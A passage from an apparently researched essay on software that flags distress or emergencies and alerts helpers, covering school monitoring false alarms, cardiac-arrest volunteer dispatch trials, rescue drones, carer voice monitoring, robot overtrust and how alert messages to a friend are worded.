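Staff in Lawrence expected alerts to be rare but got nearly 190 in the first few weeks, many outside working hours. Some mental health staff on the contact lists had no training and didn't know what the messages were. Even when an alert mentioned suicidal thoughts, state law required a parent's consent before staff could evaluate the student. The superintendent apologised to the staff at a board meeting.

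If a helper spends half an hour on each alarm, the 9,985 false alarms in the worked example take up almost 5,000 hours. The greater danger is that helpers stop taking alarms seriously. Gaggle itself warns that inaccurate alerts make educators hesitate when they need to act.

### How many false alarms are worth it

All these costs have to be set against the cost of missing someone, which may be her life. The comparison is easier with a simple formula. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, B the good a response does when it is real, and C the harm it does when it is false. Responding is better than doing nothing when:

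p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

B has to be a net figure, because armed officers can also hurt someone who really is suicidal. It is smaller than the value of a life, because most people in danger would survive without help and some would die despite it.

Suppose, with invented values, that a friend's call does 100 units of good when the alarm is real and 1 unit of harm when it is false. A police visit does 300 units of good when the alarm is real, because officers can get through a locked door, but 100 units of harm when it is false.

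| Response | Good if real | Harm if false | Alarms that must be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's call | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Police visit | 300 | 100 | 25% |

Asking the friend to call is worthwhile with up to 100 false alarms for every real one, so it is justified when 12% of alarms are real and barely justified when 1.3% are. A police visit is worthwhile only with up to three false alarms for every real one, which means at least 25% of alarms must be real. Even then, the visit does more good than the call only when the share of real alarms is above about 33%. With these values, an operator should send the police only after a second check as good as the one that raised the share to 71%.

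The same formula helps to set the software's threshold, but the operator has to apply it to the *extra* alarms that a lower threshold adds. Suppose that lowering it catches 75 of the 150 missed people and adds 20,000 false alarms. Fewer than 0.4% of the extra alarms are then real, which is below the 1% needed for a call, so on these values they do more harm than good. The operator would miss this by looking at all alarms together, because about 4.5% of them are real.

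Some harms don't depend on the number of alarms. A student who stops writing about her feelings because she knows someone may read it loses something even if the software never flags her. An operator should weigh that loss against the scheme's benefits before deciding to run it, even if the scheme responds gently to alarms.

A gentle response can also serve as the second check. A friend who calls and asks directly learns things that weren't available to the software or the reviewer, and she can ask for more help if the answer frightens her. If someone writes that she has already swallowed the pills, there isn't time for this. A call alone may do almost no good, so the operator has to send someone at once. An ambulance crew will usually do less harm than armed officers if the alarm is false, so the operator can send one on weaker evidence.

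## What trials show about sending volunteers to cardiac arrests

There is much better evidence on volunteer dispatch than on the services that act on worrying messages, because emergency services keep registers of cardiac arrests and researchers in Sweden and Denmark have run three randomised trials. Phone alerts do get strangers to run to a house and start treatment. It is less clear whether more patients survive as a result, and the largest trial, which reported in August 2026, found no improvement.

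### From the call to the first compressions

In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood. Someone nearby can keep a little blood moving by pushing hard and fast on the chest, which is the main part of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). In roughly a quarter of patients, the heart has a *shockable rhythm*, a disordered quivering that an electric shock may correct. An automated external defibrillator, a portable machine found in many public buildings, can deliver that shock.

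The chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls quickly when CPR is delayed. Healio's *CPR before EMS arrival beneficial; cellphone dispatch of laypersons effective* (2015) gives survival rates for 23,931 Swedish patients (EMS stands for emergency medical services). When CPR began within three minutes of the collapse, 15.6% survived. The share fell to 8.7% when CPR began after four to eight minutes, 4% after nine to 14 minutes, and 0.9% after more than 14 minutes.

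Suppose a woman finds her husband on the kitchen floor, gasping and unresponsive, and calls the emergency number. The dispatcher suspects a cardiac arrest, sends an ambulance and talks her through CPR, and also activates the volunteer system. An app alerts registered volunteers near the house, who can accept or ignore the alert. One runs to the kitchen and takes over CPR from the woman, who is tiring, while another follows a map to the nearest defibrillator and brings it.

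Schemes differ in how many people they alert. Healio (2022) describes a Swedish app, Heartrunner, that looks for up to 30 volunteers within 1.3 km. *Smartphone‐activated volunteer responders and survival to discharge after out‐of‐hospital cardiac arrests* (Delardes, Gregers and colleagues, 2025) describes GoodSAM, the app used in the Australian state of Victoria. GoodSAM alerts the three nearest volunteers within 500 metres in the city or 5 km in the country, and keeps sending alerts until three have accepted. Alerting a fixed number at once is probably quicker, because the system doesn't have to wait for replies, but Victoria's method makes it more likely that three people come.

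Volunteer responder programs also divide the work differently. *Advancements in Public First Responder Programs for Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kern, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) describes some that send the first volunteers to fetch a defibrillator, some that send the first volunteers straight to the patient and later ones to fetch the defibrillator, and others that ask only the nearest volunteer to fetch one. *A smartphone application for dispatch of lay responders to out-of-hospital cardiac arrests* (Berglund, Claesson and colleagues, 2018) reports a median distance to the patient of 560 metres, or 1,280 metres by way of a defibrillator.

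### More than half of the alerts are not cardiac arrests

Dispatchers must rely on a frightened caller's description, and they are often wrong about whether the patient is in cardiac arrest. In *Characterization of non-cardiac arrest PulsePoint activations in public and private settings*, Blackwood, Daya and colleagues (2023) studied 1,779 emergency calls in four American communities that activated PulsePoint, a volunteer app. Only 756 of the patients, or 42%, were in cardiac arrest. Of those, 261 were already dead and beyond treatment, so only 28% of the calls involved an arrest that anyone tried to treat.

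Other schemes had a similar share of alerts that were real arrests. Hwang, Meyer and colleagues (2025) report in *Impact of a 9-1-1-Integrated Mobile App on Bystander CPR* that 95 of 225 activations (42%) in a Florida county were real arrests. Berglund and colleagues' figure for Sweden was 33%, but they counted only arrests that ambulance crews treated, so it should be compared with the American 28%. In the Dutch province of Limburg, where volunteers get about one alert a year, slightly under half of alerts were real, according to *Characteristics of a novel citizen rescue system for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*.

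These positive predictive values are not much better than the one-third of Gaggle's alerts that school officials in Lawrence took seriously. But many of the false alarms in Lawrence came from homework, whereas most of the 1,023 Americans who weren't in cardiac arrest still needed medical help. The most common problems were fainting, confusion, seizures, overdoses and choking, and ambulances took 76% of these patients to hospital. Only 48 had no medical problem, and some of those were asleep. A false alarm also adds little burden because an ambulance is coming anyway.

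Hildebrandt (2026) reports in *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders* that dispatchers in the Copenhagen region alerted volunteers in only 57% of the 4,320 cardiac arrests that met the criteria. Some of these omissions were probably sensible, for example when an ambulance was already nearby. But among patients over 80, dispatchers alerted volunteers for 59.3% of men and 45.5% of women, a gap that surprised the dispatchers. The researchers suspect that arrests in women are harder to recognise over the phone, and are now listening to recordings of the calls.

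The emergency service has since made the activation button easier to reach, and dispatchers have been using it more. The researchers could find this fault because a cardiac arrest leaves a medical record whether or not a volunteer comes, while a student's hidden despair does not.

### Who answers the alert

Most volunteers ignore any given alert, or never see it. *Predictive Dispatch of Volunteer First Responders* (Khalemsky, Khalemsky and colleagues, 2023) cites response rates of 17% to 47% in recent studies. Acceptance rates vary by place. Kern and colleagues report 38% for GoodSAM in Australia and New Zealand, but 16% in London and 15% in the English East Midlands.

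Accepting an alert doesn't always lead to giving CPR. In an early survey of PulsePoint users, *Implementation of the PulsePoint smartphone application for crowd-sourcing bystander resuscitation*, 690 respondents had received an alert. Of these, 157 set out, 110 arrived, and 37 found someone unconscious and not breathing normally. Ten got there before the ambulance and found a patient who needed resuscitation, and eight of them gave CPR. Only 21% of the users invited to the survey completed it, and keen volunteers were probably more likely to reply, so the real drop-off may be steeper.

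In Hwang and colleagues' survey, 48 of 128 respondents set out. The usual reasons for not going were being unavailable, seeing that professionals had already arrived, and not noticing the alert. These reasons have little to do with courage or goodwill, and better software might keep volunteers from missing alerts.

A low response rate matters less when the system alerts many people. If each volunteer has a 20% chance of responding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three responds is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With ten volunteers it is 89%. This may partly explain why only 8% of alarms in Copenhagen went unaccepted, although the city's volunteers may also be unusually willing. But Khalemsky and colleagues warn that alerting more people can lead to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each person assumes that someone else will go, and that too many alerts can make volunteers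 less willing to respond.

Researchers have suggested predicting who will ignore an alert, so that the system can call a substitute immediately. Their data came from 112 people in a Philadelphia neighbourhood who had agreed to take the antidote naloxone to people overdosing on opioids. Only 17% of alerted volunteers accepted and 11.9% arrived. The best models were about 79% accurate at predicting that a volunteer would ignore an alert. They relied heavily on the volunteer's past behaviour, so they would be less useful for new volunteers, or for a friend who gets only one alert in her life.

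*What to expect from a smartphone dispatch application for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (2025) reports that a national scheme in France sent 1,078,082 alerts over almost five years. Volunteers responded 30,186 times, to 24,159 arrests. They arrived before the ambulance in 15% of those arrests and started chest compressions in 2,585. That is about 417 alerts for each patient who got CPR from a volunteer before the ambulance arrived. This may still be reasonable, since an ignored alert takes up a few seconds of a volunteer's time.

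A scheme can lose patients at every stage, as a count from the German city of Aachen shows. According to *The impact of smartphone-dispatched CPR-trained volunteers on OHCA outcomes* (OHCA is out-of-hospital cardiac arrest), there were 852 resuscitations:

| Stage | Patients remaining |
|---|---|
| Resuscitations | 852 |
| The dispatcher recognised the arrest and alerted volunteers | 312 |
| At least one volunteer accepted | 158 |
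| A volunteer arrived before the ambulance and started CPR | 101 |

The biggest loss came before any volunteer was alerted, when dispatchers didn't recognise 540 patients' cardiac arrests from the call. Recruiting more volunteers would not have helped these patients.

### What it does to the volunteers

Volunteers may find a corpse, or fail to save someone while the family watches. In *General practice and cardiac arrest community first response in Ireland*, where the volunteers were family doctors, a quarter of the patients were already dead when help arrived.

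Lasting harm nevertheless seems rare. Kern and colleagues studied a year of alarms in the Copenhagen region. Of 1,621 volunteers, 22 (1.4%) said the experience had affected them severely, and three of those 22 had follow-up from a professional. One volunteer broke a leg while running to the scene and three had minor injuries, but more than 99% wanted to continue. In Australia and New Zealand, 0.6% of GoodSAM volunteers screened positive for probable post-traumatic stress disorder two weeks after an alarm, and the researchers did not link any of these cases to the alarm.

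Both results depend on volunteers answering questions, and the most distressed may not have answered. The volunteers had also chosen this role, and many were health workers, so the low rates of harm may not apply to a friend who gets a message that someone she loves may be suicidal.

Delardes and colleagues are more worried about volunteers who arrive too late to help. Volunteers attended 1,158 arrests in Victoria but reached 594 of them after the ambulance, when their presence made no detectable difference to survival. These volunteers may see something distressing without being able to help, so the researchers want safeguards that limit their exposure, and debriefing for those who attend.

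### Stockholm: does an alert lead to more CPR?

The first large trial ran in Stockholm from April 2012 to December 2013 and tested whether alerting volunteers gets more patients CPR before professionals arrive. When a dispatcher suspected an arrest, a computer used the phone network to locate trained volunteers within 500 metres. Whether it then alerted them was random, so the two groups of patients should have been alike in everything else, including how fast their ambulances came.

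Ringh (2014) analysed 667 arrests in the trial, which is part of the doctoral thesis *Out of hospital cardiac arrest*. When the system alerted volunteers, 62% of patients got CPR from a bystander, compared with 48% when it did not, a difference of 13.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 21.2). This means about one extra patient got early CPR for every seven arrests in which the system called volunteers.

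This is strong evidence that the alerts changed what people did. The trial's main outcome was CPR, so we can learn little from it about survival. Hwang and colleagues note that clinical outcomes didn't change significantly.

### SAMBA: can an app tell volunteers what to do?

SAMBA, a trial in Stockholm and Västra Götaland, used an app to alert volunteers for every patient. The app told one group to pick up a defibrillator on the way and the other to go directly to the patient and start CPR. *Effect of Smartphone Dispatch of Volunteer Responders on Automated External Defibrillators* (2023) reports the results for 947 arrests between December 2018 and January 2020.

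Bystanders attached a defibrillator to 13.2% of patients when the app directed volunteers to fetch one, and to 9.5% when it didn't. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.3 to 7.9 percentage points, so the instruction may have helped somewhat or not at all. People who weren't using the app attached most of the defibrillators in both groups, which limited the effect the instruction could have.

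Compliance was only 31%, which is the more useful finding for anyone who designs instructions. Karolinska Institutet (2022), the university behind the trial, says the researchers think many volunteers had a defibrillator close at hand and decided for themselves what to do. That may have been good judgement, since a volunteer who can see that the nearest defibrillator is behind a locked door shouldn't try to fetch it. But it means that SAMBA tested an instruction most volunteers didn't follow, so it can't show whether fetching a defibrillator is the better plan. Delardes and colleagues report that a planned second phase didn't go ahead because of the poor compliance, volunteers switching to the other group's task, and pandemic restrictions.

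### HeartRunner: do more patients survive?

The European Society of Cardiology (2026) announced the results of HeartRunner on 31 August. This trial in the Copenhagen region was the first of the three to make survival its main outcome. Researchers randomly assigned emergency calls for suspected arrests to the usual response, either alone or with volunteers. They analysed 2,060 suspected arrests in two groups, based on how long a volunteer would probably take to reach the patient after the alert.

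| Estimated time to reach the patient | Outcome | Volunteers alerted | Not alerted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 9 minutes | CPR from a bystander | 86% | 75% |
| 3 to 9 minutes | Shock from a bystander | 14% | 6% |
| 3 to 9 minutes | Alive after 30 days | 13% | 14% |
| Under 3 minutes | Alive after 30 days | 15% | 17% |

Neither difference in survival was statistically significant, so there is no reason to think volunteers did harm. The trial also found no difference in how many patients survived with good brain function, and raised no safety concerns about using untrained volunteers.

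Fredrik Folke, who led the trial, thinks the ambulances arrived too quickly, in about seven minutes, for volunteers to add much. A volunteer's travel time starts only after the dispatcher has recognised the arrest and sent the alert, so someone who needs six minutes may arrive at the same time as the crew. This is plausible, but it explains the result in the second group better than in the first, where volunteers were within three minutes of the patient and should often have had a useful head start. Survival was no better in that group either. The volunteers may have taken longer than estimated, since the estimate was based on distance and left out the time people need to get ready, or there may have been too few patients to detect a benefit.

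The trial could have missed a modest benefit by chance. If it split its 2,060 patients evenly, the uncertainty in the overall difference in survival is about three percentage points either way, so the results are consistent with anything from about four fewer survivors per 100 patients to two more.

There was also little reason to expect more than a modest benefit from the extra CPR. In the Swedish data that Healio reported in 2015, 10.5% of patients survived if they got CPR before the ambulance arrived and 4% if they didn't. Even if CPR caused that whole difference, giving it to 11 more patients in every 100 would raise survival by only 0.7 percentage points, too little for this trial to detect.

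Ringh found that 71% of patients survived after a shock from a public defibrillator, compared with 31% after a shock from an ambulance crew. If bystander shocks had raised survival by the same 40 percentage points in Copenhagen, where eight more patients per 100 got one, there would have been about three more survivors per 100, and the trial would probably have shown some sign of them. It didn't, so the 40 points very likely reflect other advantages as well as the earlier shock. Ringh's patients had collapsed in public, where people often see it happen and a defibrillator may be a few steps away.

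### Comparing patients by who arrived first

Observational studies have often reported more favourable results for volunteers than trials have. Delardes and colleagues examined 9,196 arrests in Victoria and found that the odds of survival were 37% higher when a volunteer arrived before the ambulance than when none came. If 13% of patients survive when no volunteer comes, that would mean about 17% survive when one arrives first. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.02 to 1.85, so the true effect could be close to nothing.

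Comparing patients by who reached them first can mislead, because arrival order wasn't randomized. Volunteers are more likely to beat a slow ambulance, and patients who wait for slow ambulances are more likely to die. As an invented example, suppose volunteers have no effect on survival. Of 100 patients with a fast ambulance, 20% survive, and volunteers arrive first for 20 of them. Of 100 with a slow ambulance, 5% survive, and volunteers arrive first for 60. Survival is then about 9% among the patients volunteers reached first and 15% among the rest. Volunteers look harmful here only because they arrived first more often when the ambulance was slow.

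Other differences favour the volunteers. In Victoria, 34.6% of the patients they reached first had a shockable rhythm, which improves the odds of survival, compared with 26% of patients without a volunteer. The volunteers' CPR may have kept the heart in that rhythm, in which case the difference is part of the benefit. Or they may have reached people with more treatable arrests. The register data can't separate these explanations.

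Delardes and colleagues adjusted for ambulance time, age, location, whether anyone saw the collapse and several other factors. Before the adjustment, survival was similar whether or not a volunteer came, so the result depends on the adjustment being right. Volunteers who arrived after the ambulance made no difference, which supports the result. If neighbourhoods with many volunteers merely had healthier residents, these volunteers' patients should have done better too.

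*Rapid action by bystanders plays a crucial role in cardiac arrest* (Hansen, 2026) describes a less favourable result from a Danish register study of 21,413 patients. Survival was no different whether a volunteer (or another first responder, such as a firefighter) or an ambulance crew gave the first chest compressions. Survival was about 2.5 times higher when someone already at the scene started them. A Swiss study from the year before also found no increase in survival with volunteers.

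The Danish comparison has the same weakness, probably in the opposite direction. It counts patients as helped by volunteers only if nobody had started CPR before the volunteers arrived, which excludes those for whom a volunteer took over from an exhausted wife. Patients whose first help came from an ambulance crew may also have been closer to an ambulance. Søren Mikkelsen, who heads the research unit that ran the study, warned that finding no difference doesn't prove that volunteers have no effect.

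Mikkelsen's team concluded that money might be better spent on teaching the public what to do and on helping call handlers to guide them. That is reasonable, since someone already at the scene can help minutes before anyone else arrives. But it may not work either. The American College of Cardiology's *RACE-CARS* (2026) describes a North Carolina trial that combined public education with changes to the ambulance service, and Pkhakadze (2026), in *Community CPR and EMS intervention program did not increase survival*, reports that the programme didn't raise survival.

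Randomised trials have shown that a system can find people near an emergency, get some of them to go, and raise the share of patients who receive CPR. Copenhagen's trial also showed more defibrillation. No trial has shown that more patients live, and where ambulances arrive in about seven minutes, any gain in survival is probably small. The gain might be larger in rural areas. Kern and colleagues report that in less populated parts of Sweden, ambulances take more than ten minutes, while volunteers still need only four or five. Victoria's positive result is consistent with this, because the median ambulance time was ten minutes when volunteers got there first, but a trial would have to confirm that the gain is larger where ambulances are slower.

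### How much of this applies to emotional distress?

Like volunteer dispatch, systems that infer distress turn a signal into a request to someone nearby or someone who knows the person well, but they differ in almost every feature that made volunteer dispatch work.

| | Volunteer dispatch | Systems that act on inferred distress |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A caller reports a collapse and a dispatcher suspects cardiac arrest | Software flags words, a face or body signals |
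| Checking the trigger | The volunteer can see whether the person is unconscious | The person may say she is fine, truthfully or not |
| Task | CPR or fetching a defibrillator, much the same for every patient | Asking, listening and judging the danger, different for every person |
| Training | Usually a CPR course; some schemes require none, others a medical qualification | From a web page for ChatGPT's trusted contacts to 20 sessions for Tree Hole's volunteers |
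| Helper's consent | Registers in advance and can ignore any alert | Trusted contacts agree in advance; police officers and school staff may have no choice |
| Watched person's consent | Unconscious, but usually someone present has asked for help | From switching the feature on to not knowing that it exists |
| Professional help | An ambulance is already on its way | Often none unless the helper calls for it |

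The training row for volunteer dispatch draws on *Smartphone-based alert of community first responders*, a survey of 35 schemes in 19 countries. It found that 69% of the schemes required some training in basic life support. Training may matter less for CPR than for a conversation about suicide, because a dispatcher can talk an untrained person through chest compressions over the phone. But even in cardiac schemes, volunteers without a health care background have felt underprepared to support the patient's relatives, according to research cited by Delardes and colleagues.

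The last row limits how far HeartRunner's results apply to other systems. In Copenhagen, an ambulance was also on its way and only seven minutes away. When ChatGPT alerts the student's friend, usually nobody else is coming, and the danger may last for hours. A call might therefore help the student, even though volunteers brought no measurable benefit when added to a fast ambulance service.

The cardiac trials can't settle this because they leave out the emergencies that distress detection is meant to prevent. The Stockholm trial excluded suicides and poisonings, according to its entry in Veeva's trial register, *the use of mobile phones in out of hospital cardiac arrest*. Victoria's scheme doesn't send volunteers if the call handler knows the cause is a hanging, an overdose or an assault. Callers don't always know or manage to explain the cause, and Delardes and colleagues found 41 instances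 of volunteers attending hangings, overdoses, injuries and other arrests without a medical cause.

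## How people respond when a machine tells them whom to help and how

Volunteer dispatch relies on people who registered in advance. After a bombing in a concert hall, the only people close enough to help may be strangers who never signed up, so a system that recruits them has to estimate who is likely to agree.

### Choosing helpers by how they talk

IDEA is a design for a rescue robot or drone that guesses whether a survivor will help an injured person nearby. Its developers, who include computer scientists and social psychologists, drew on research suggesting that most people caught in an emergency come to see themselves as one group and help each other, while a minority look after themselves. When the drone finds an injured person with another survivor nearby, it estimates from the survivor's words how they are likely to behave, then either asks them to help or calls a professional rescuer.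 A system that inferred one person's distress and another's willingness to help could be wrong about both.

Kordoni, Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Are we in this together?*, built the part that interprets language. They used YouTube videos to collect 200 remarks that survivors of attacks, fires and shootings recalled from the evacuation. Two raters marked whether each remark showed a shared identity. "We've got to go now!" did, but "A bomb has gone off!" didn't, because it only reports what happened. Given one remark of each kind, a language model trained on these labels would score the one that showed a shared identity higher about 89% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers measured it on 63 remarks that they had also used to tune the model.

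The researchers then treated 54 other remarks as 54 encounters between a drone, a survivor and a victim. They calculated that the expected number of evacuations was 149 for a drone using the model, 145.4 for one that always called a rescuer, and 138.8 for one that always asked the survivor. The model's advantage over always calling a rescuer was therefore about 2.5%. Even that assumes people act as their words suggest, but someone who shouts that a bomb has gone off may be trying to warn everyone else.

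Smith, who interviewed IDEA's Amel Bennaceur for BCS, the British computing institute, reports that the system cut evacuation times by 13.6% on average. This result also comes from simulations, because testing in a real emergency would be dangerous. Bennaceur said IDEA makes little difference when there are plenty of rescuers or when nearly everyone is hurt.

### Average speed or a guaranteed limit

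A drone that minimises the average wait may leave some victims waiting far too long. Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues (2026), in *FormIDEAble*, describe a successor to IDEA that also has to meet a safety requirement. It looks for the strategy with the lowest expected cost, such as time, among those that satisfy:

P(the victim gets help within the limit) ≥ the required probability

In an invented example, a rescuer needs six minutes to reach the victim. A willing survivor needs two, but if the survivor refuses, the drone has wasted a minute and the victim waits seven. If q is the chance that the survivor agrees, the average wait after asking is 2q + 7(1 − q) minutes. This is less than six when q is above 20%. But if the victim must get help within six minutes with 90% probability, the drone should ask only when q is at least 90%. (If rescuers are plentiful, it can simply call one and ask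 the survivor as well, much as volunteer schemes do with ambulances.)

In simulations with 800 evacuees and nine rescuers, FormIDEAble evacuated people faster than IDEA. It was not measurably faster than always calling a rescuer, but it called rescuers less often. The safety guarantee holds only if the estimate of q is right, and in these tests the estimate came from a model trained on data from the same simulator.

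FormIDEAble's estimate can draw on demographic cues as well as speech. Bennaceur told Smith that men are more likely to help women in emergencies, and that young people are more likely to help older people. A robot that acted on such averages would keep asking young men and pass over a willing woman of sixty. Kordoni and colleagues warn that a system that understands only English could lower the chances of survival for people who don't speak it. Asking "Can you help me move someone?" would often be simpler, because the answer takes seconds and is better evidence than an overheard remark.

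Willingness to help is also a weaker qualification for talking to someone about suicide than for a physical rescue. Almost any able-bodied stranger can help carry someone out of a building, but the flatmate keenest to help the student may be the person she is most upset with.

### When the helper is also the watched person

People who look after a relative with dementia already know whom to help. A team led by the University of Virginia built a system that monitors the carer's voice and gives advice when it detects anger, so the carer is both the helper and the person being monitored. *Integrating Voice-Based Machine Learning Technology into Complex Home Environments* (Gao, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) describes a microphone that records the room and software that cuts the sound into five-second clips. The software discards clips without speech, then those without the voice of the carer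 or the patient, and checks the rest for anger and verbal conflict. If it finds either, the carer may get a tip by phone, such as to breathe deeply or take a break.

In six homes, the anger detector's F1 score was between 85% and 97%. It was scored against the judgements of outside listeners, because the carers' own reports sometimes disagreed with the software. Gao and colleagues concluded that people are often bad at recognising their own emotions. That may be true, but the listeners could judge only displayed emotion, and a carer who shouts to ask what's for dinner can sound angry without being angry. Displayed anger may still be the right thing to detect, since the patient also hears only the voice, but a message telling the carer that she is angry is harder to justify.

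The wording of the tips affected whether carers followed them. Some found certain messages insensitive and harsh, and said this put them off following the advice. After the team rewrote those messages, the complaints stopped and the carers felt encouraged to follow the advice. They also wanted specific suggestions, such as playing with the family cat, instead of a general reminder to do something enjoyable.

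There is little evidence so far that the system helps. Ten of 11 carers completed the four-month study in Ko, Wright and colleagues (2024), *Effects of Smarthealth Intervention on Dementia Caregivers' Reactions and Emotions*, which had no comparison group. Their reactions to the patient's symptoms changed significantly, but other measures of their emotions did not. John Stankovic, one of the project's leaders, told the University of Virginia that encouraging words in the morning were the most valuable of the automated tools, though a phone can send those without listening to anyone.

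Few carers wanted the microphone. *Recruitment Challenges and Strategies in a Technology-Based Intervention for Dementia Caregivers* (Ko, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team contacted 201 carers to enrol 11, and that 30 refused because of privacy. The university says the system keeps no record of what people say, but Gao and colleagues describe storing the audio clips and having five people listen to them. A carer would probably want to know that before agreeing.

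In Hong Kong, Kor, Tsang and colleagues predicted when 120 dementia carers would be receptive to a prompt to do a short mindfulness exercise (*Developing and Testing a Brief Mindfulness Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention to Reduce Stress*, 2026). They used phone data such as location and time of day, but not the microphone. The carers' stress fell over the 18 days. But this study had no control group either, and it admitted only carers with raised stress, some of whom would probably have improved anyway.

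Other systems alert the carer to the patient's state. One called BESI uses sensors and smartwatches to predict agitation in someone with dementia, then notifies the carer and suggests what to do. Ten carers interviewed for *Dementia Caregiver Experiences and Recommendations* were generally positive about it. But in *Caregiver Responses to Remote Activity Monitor Alerts of Persons with Dementia*, Zmora, Finlay and colleagues (2019) cite earlier research that found alerts about a patient's movements could be reassuring at some times and highly stressful at others.

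### Following a robot that has already failed

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on obeying a machine in an emergency. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the researchers asked 42 volunteers, mostly students, to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice, and for others it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down.

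The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building rather than the marked one they had entered through. Robinette said that all of them followed it, however badly it had performed before. They began to question it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

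The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure for people under time pressure. In their earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. But the volunteers had just spent several minutes following this robot at a researcher's request, and some may have guessed that the fire was staged and that they were supposed to keep following. The experiment is therefore good evidence that past errors don't reliably make people cautious, but weaker evidence of what they would do if they believed their lives were at risk. Wagner (2024), one of Robinette's co-authors, still maintains in the talk *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* that people tend to overtrust robots in evacuations.

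Other people's behaviour may counteract this. Kordoni and colleagues cite research in which people were less likely to follow a robot's directions when those around them went another way. But a friend who reads an alert alone at midnight can't see how anyone else would respond.

### Ignoring alerts that are usually wrong

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that monitors emergency calls in Copenhagen and can alert the dispatcher on screen when it detects a possible cardiac arrest. For each detection, they randomized whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The main analysis covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

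| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. If the dispatchers had acted on every alert they saw, they would have recognised the 22 arrests they missed and identified the others about 20 seconds sooner.

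Across all 169,049 calls it processed, the software recognised 85% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. Many had hoped for more, because the World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* had quoted 95% before the trial. Only 17.8% of the software's alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software also gave no reasons for its alerts. A trained dispatcher who can hear the caller, and who has learned that four in five alerts are false, has some reason to rely on her own judgement.

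She may still be wrong to ignore the alerts. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that acting on every alert would have found 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That would have increased the number of ambulances sent by only 2.7%, which seems worthwhile if the city can spare them.

The alerts may have had a worthwhile effect that the trial was too small to confirm. Dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 percentage points. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the effect between about two points worse and seven points better.

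The students may have obeyed because they had seconds to decide, no training and little other information. The dispatchers had six weeks of training, a caller on the line and long experience of false alerts, which may be why they did not obey. A friend who gets one alert in her life is probably more like the students and may treat a false alarm as fact. A school counsellor who gets several a day is more like the dispatchers and may overlook the one that matters. If so, making every alert more forceful might help the counsellor but would make the friend's mistake worse. This is a guess from two very different experiments, and a text message has less presence than a robot with glowing arms.

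### Suggesting words instead of giving orders

Software can also suggest what to say once a helper has agreed to help. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Human–AI collaboration enables more empathic conversations* with 300 users of TalkLife, a website where people with mental health problems support each other. Each user replied to ten posts. The researchers randomly chose which users would get help from HAILEY, a program that suggested changes to their drafts, such as replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" Users could accept a suggestion, rewrite it or ignore it.

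A separate program scored each reply for empathy from 0 to 6. The average was 1.77 with HAILEY and 1.48 without. This 19.6% gain is only 0.29 points because both averages were low. Other TalkLife users who compared the replies preferred those written with HAILEY 47% of the time and those written without it 37% of the time, and rated the rest equal. Empathy scores rose most, by 39%, among people who said they found it hard to write replies, though the researchers made this comparison only after the trial.

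Basic training may matter at least as much as HAILEY's feedback. Everyone in the trial first had a short lesson on empathy. Replies from the group without HAILEY then scored 0.37 points higher than the original TalkLife replies to the same posts. Some of that difference probably arose because people who volunteer for such a study care more about supporting others.

Sharma and colleagues judged how much empathy the replies in the trial expressed, not whether they helped anyone or how the original posters felt on reading them. The posts were old, and participants wrote their replies outside TalkLife. The researchers argue that expressed empathy goes with better results in psychotherapy, but that is a correlation from a different setting.

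The researchers also removed posts about suicide and self-harm, which they recommended passing to therapists, so the study provides little evidence about the conversations that matter most here. The filter missed at least one post about self-harm because its author had put spaces between the letters of "cut". About 70% of participants felt more confident about giving support afterwards. That is welcome if they are replying to someone with a stressful job, but it could be a drawback if it leads an untrained person to handle a crisis alone.

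### Two ways to tell a friend about Sam

Suppose software has flagged something that Sam typed, and the operator has to choose between two messages to Sam's friend.

| What the friend needs to know | "Sam is suicidal, go now" | "Sam may be having a hard time; this may be wrong; you can decline" |
|---|---|---|
| How certain is this? | Presents a guess as a fact | Admits possible error, but not how likely it is |
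| Where does it come from? | Not stated | Not stated |
| What is the task, and where does it end? | Go, with nothing about what to do on arrival | None, except that refusing is allowed |
| When should professionals take over? | Not stated | Not stated |

The first message will probably get the friend to act, but she may arrive in a panic and refuse to believe Sam's denials if it's wrong, or find Sam unconscious without having called an ambulance if it's right. The second message is clearer about the possibility of error and kinder to the friend, but it leaves out the most important fact. A busy friend might reasonably take "a hard time" to mean a bad week at work and wait until Saturday.

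A better message would be specific about the concern and modest about the evidence:

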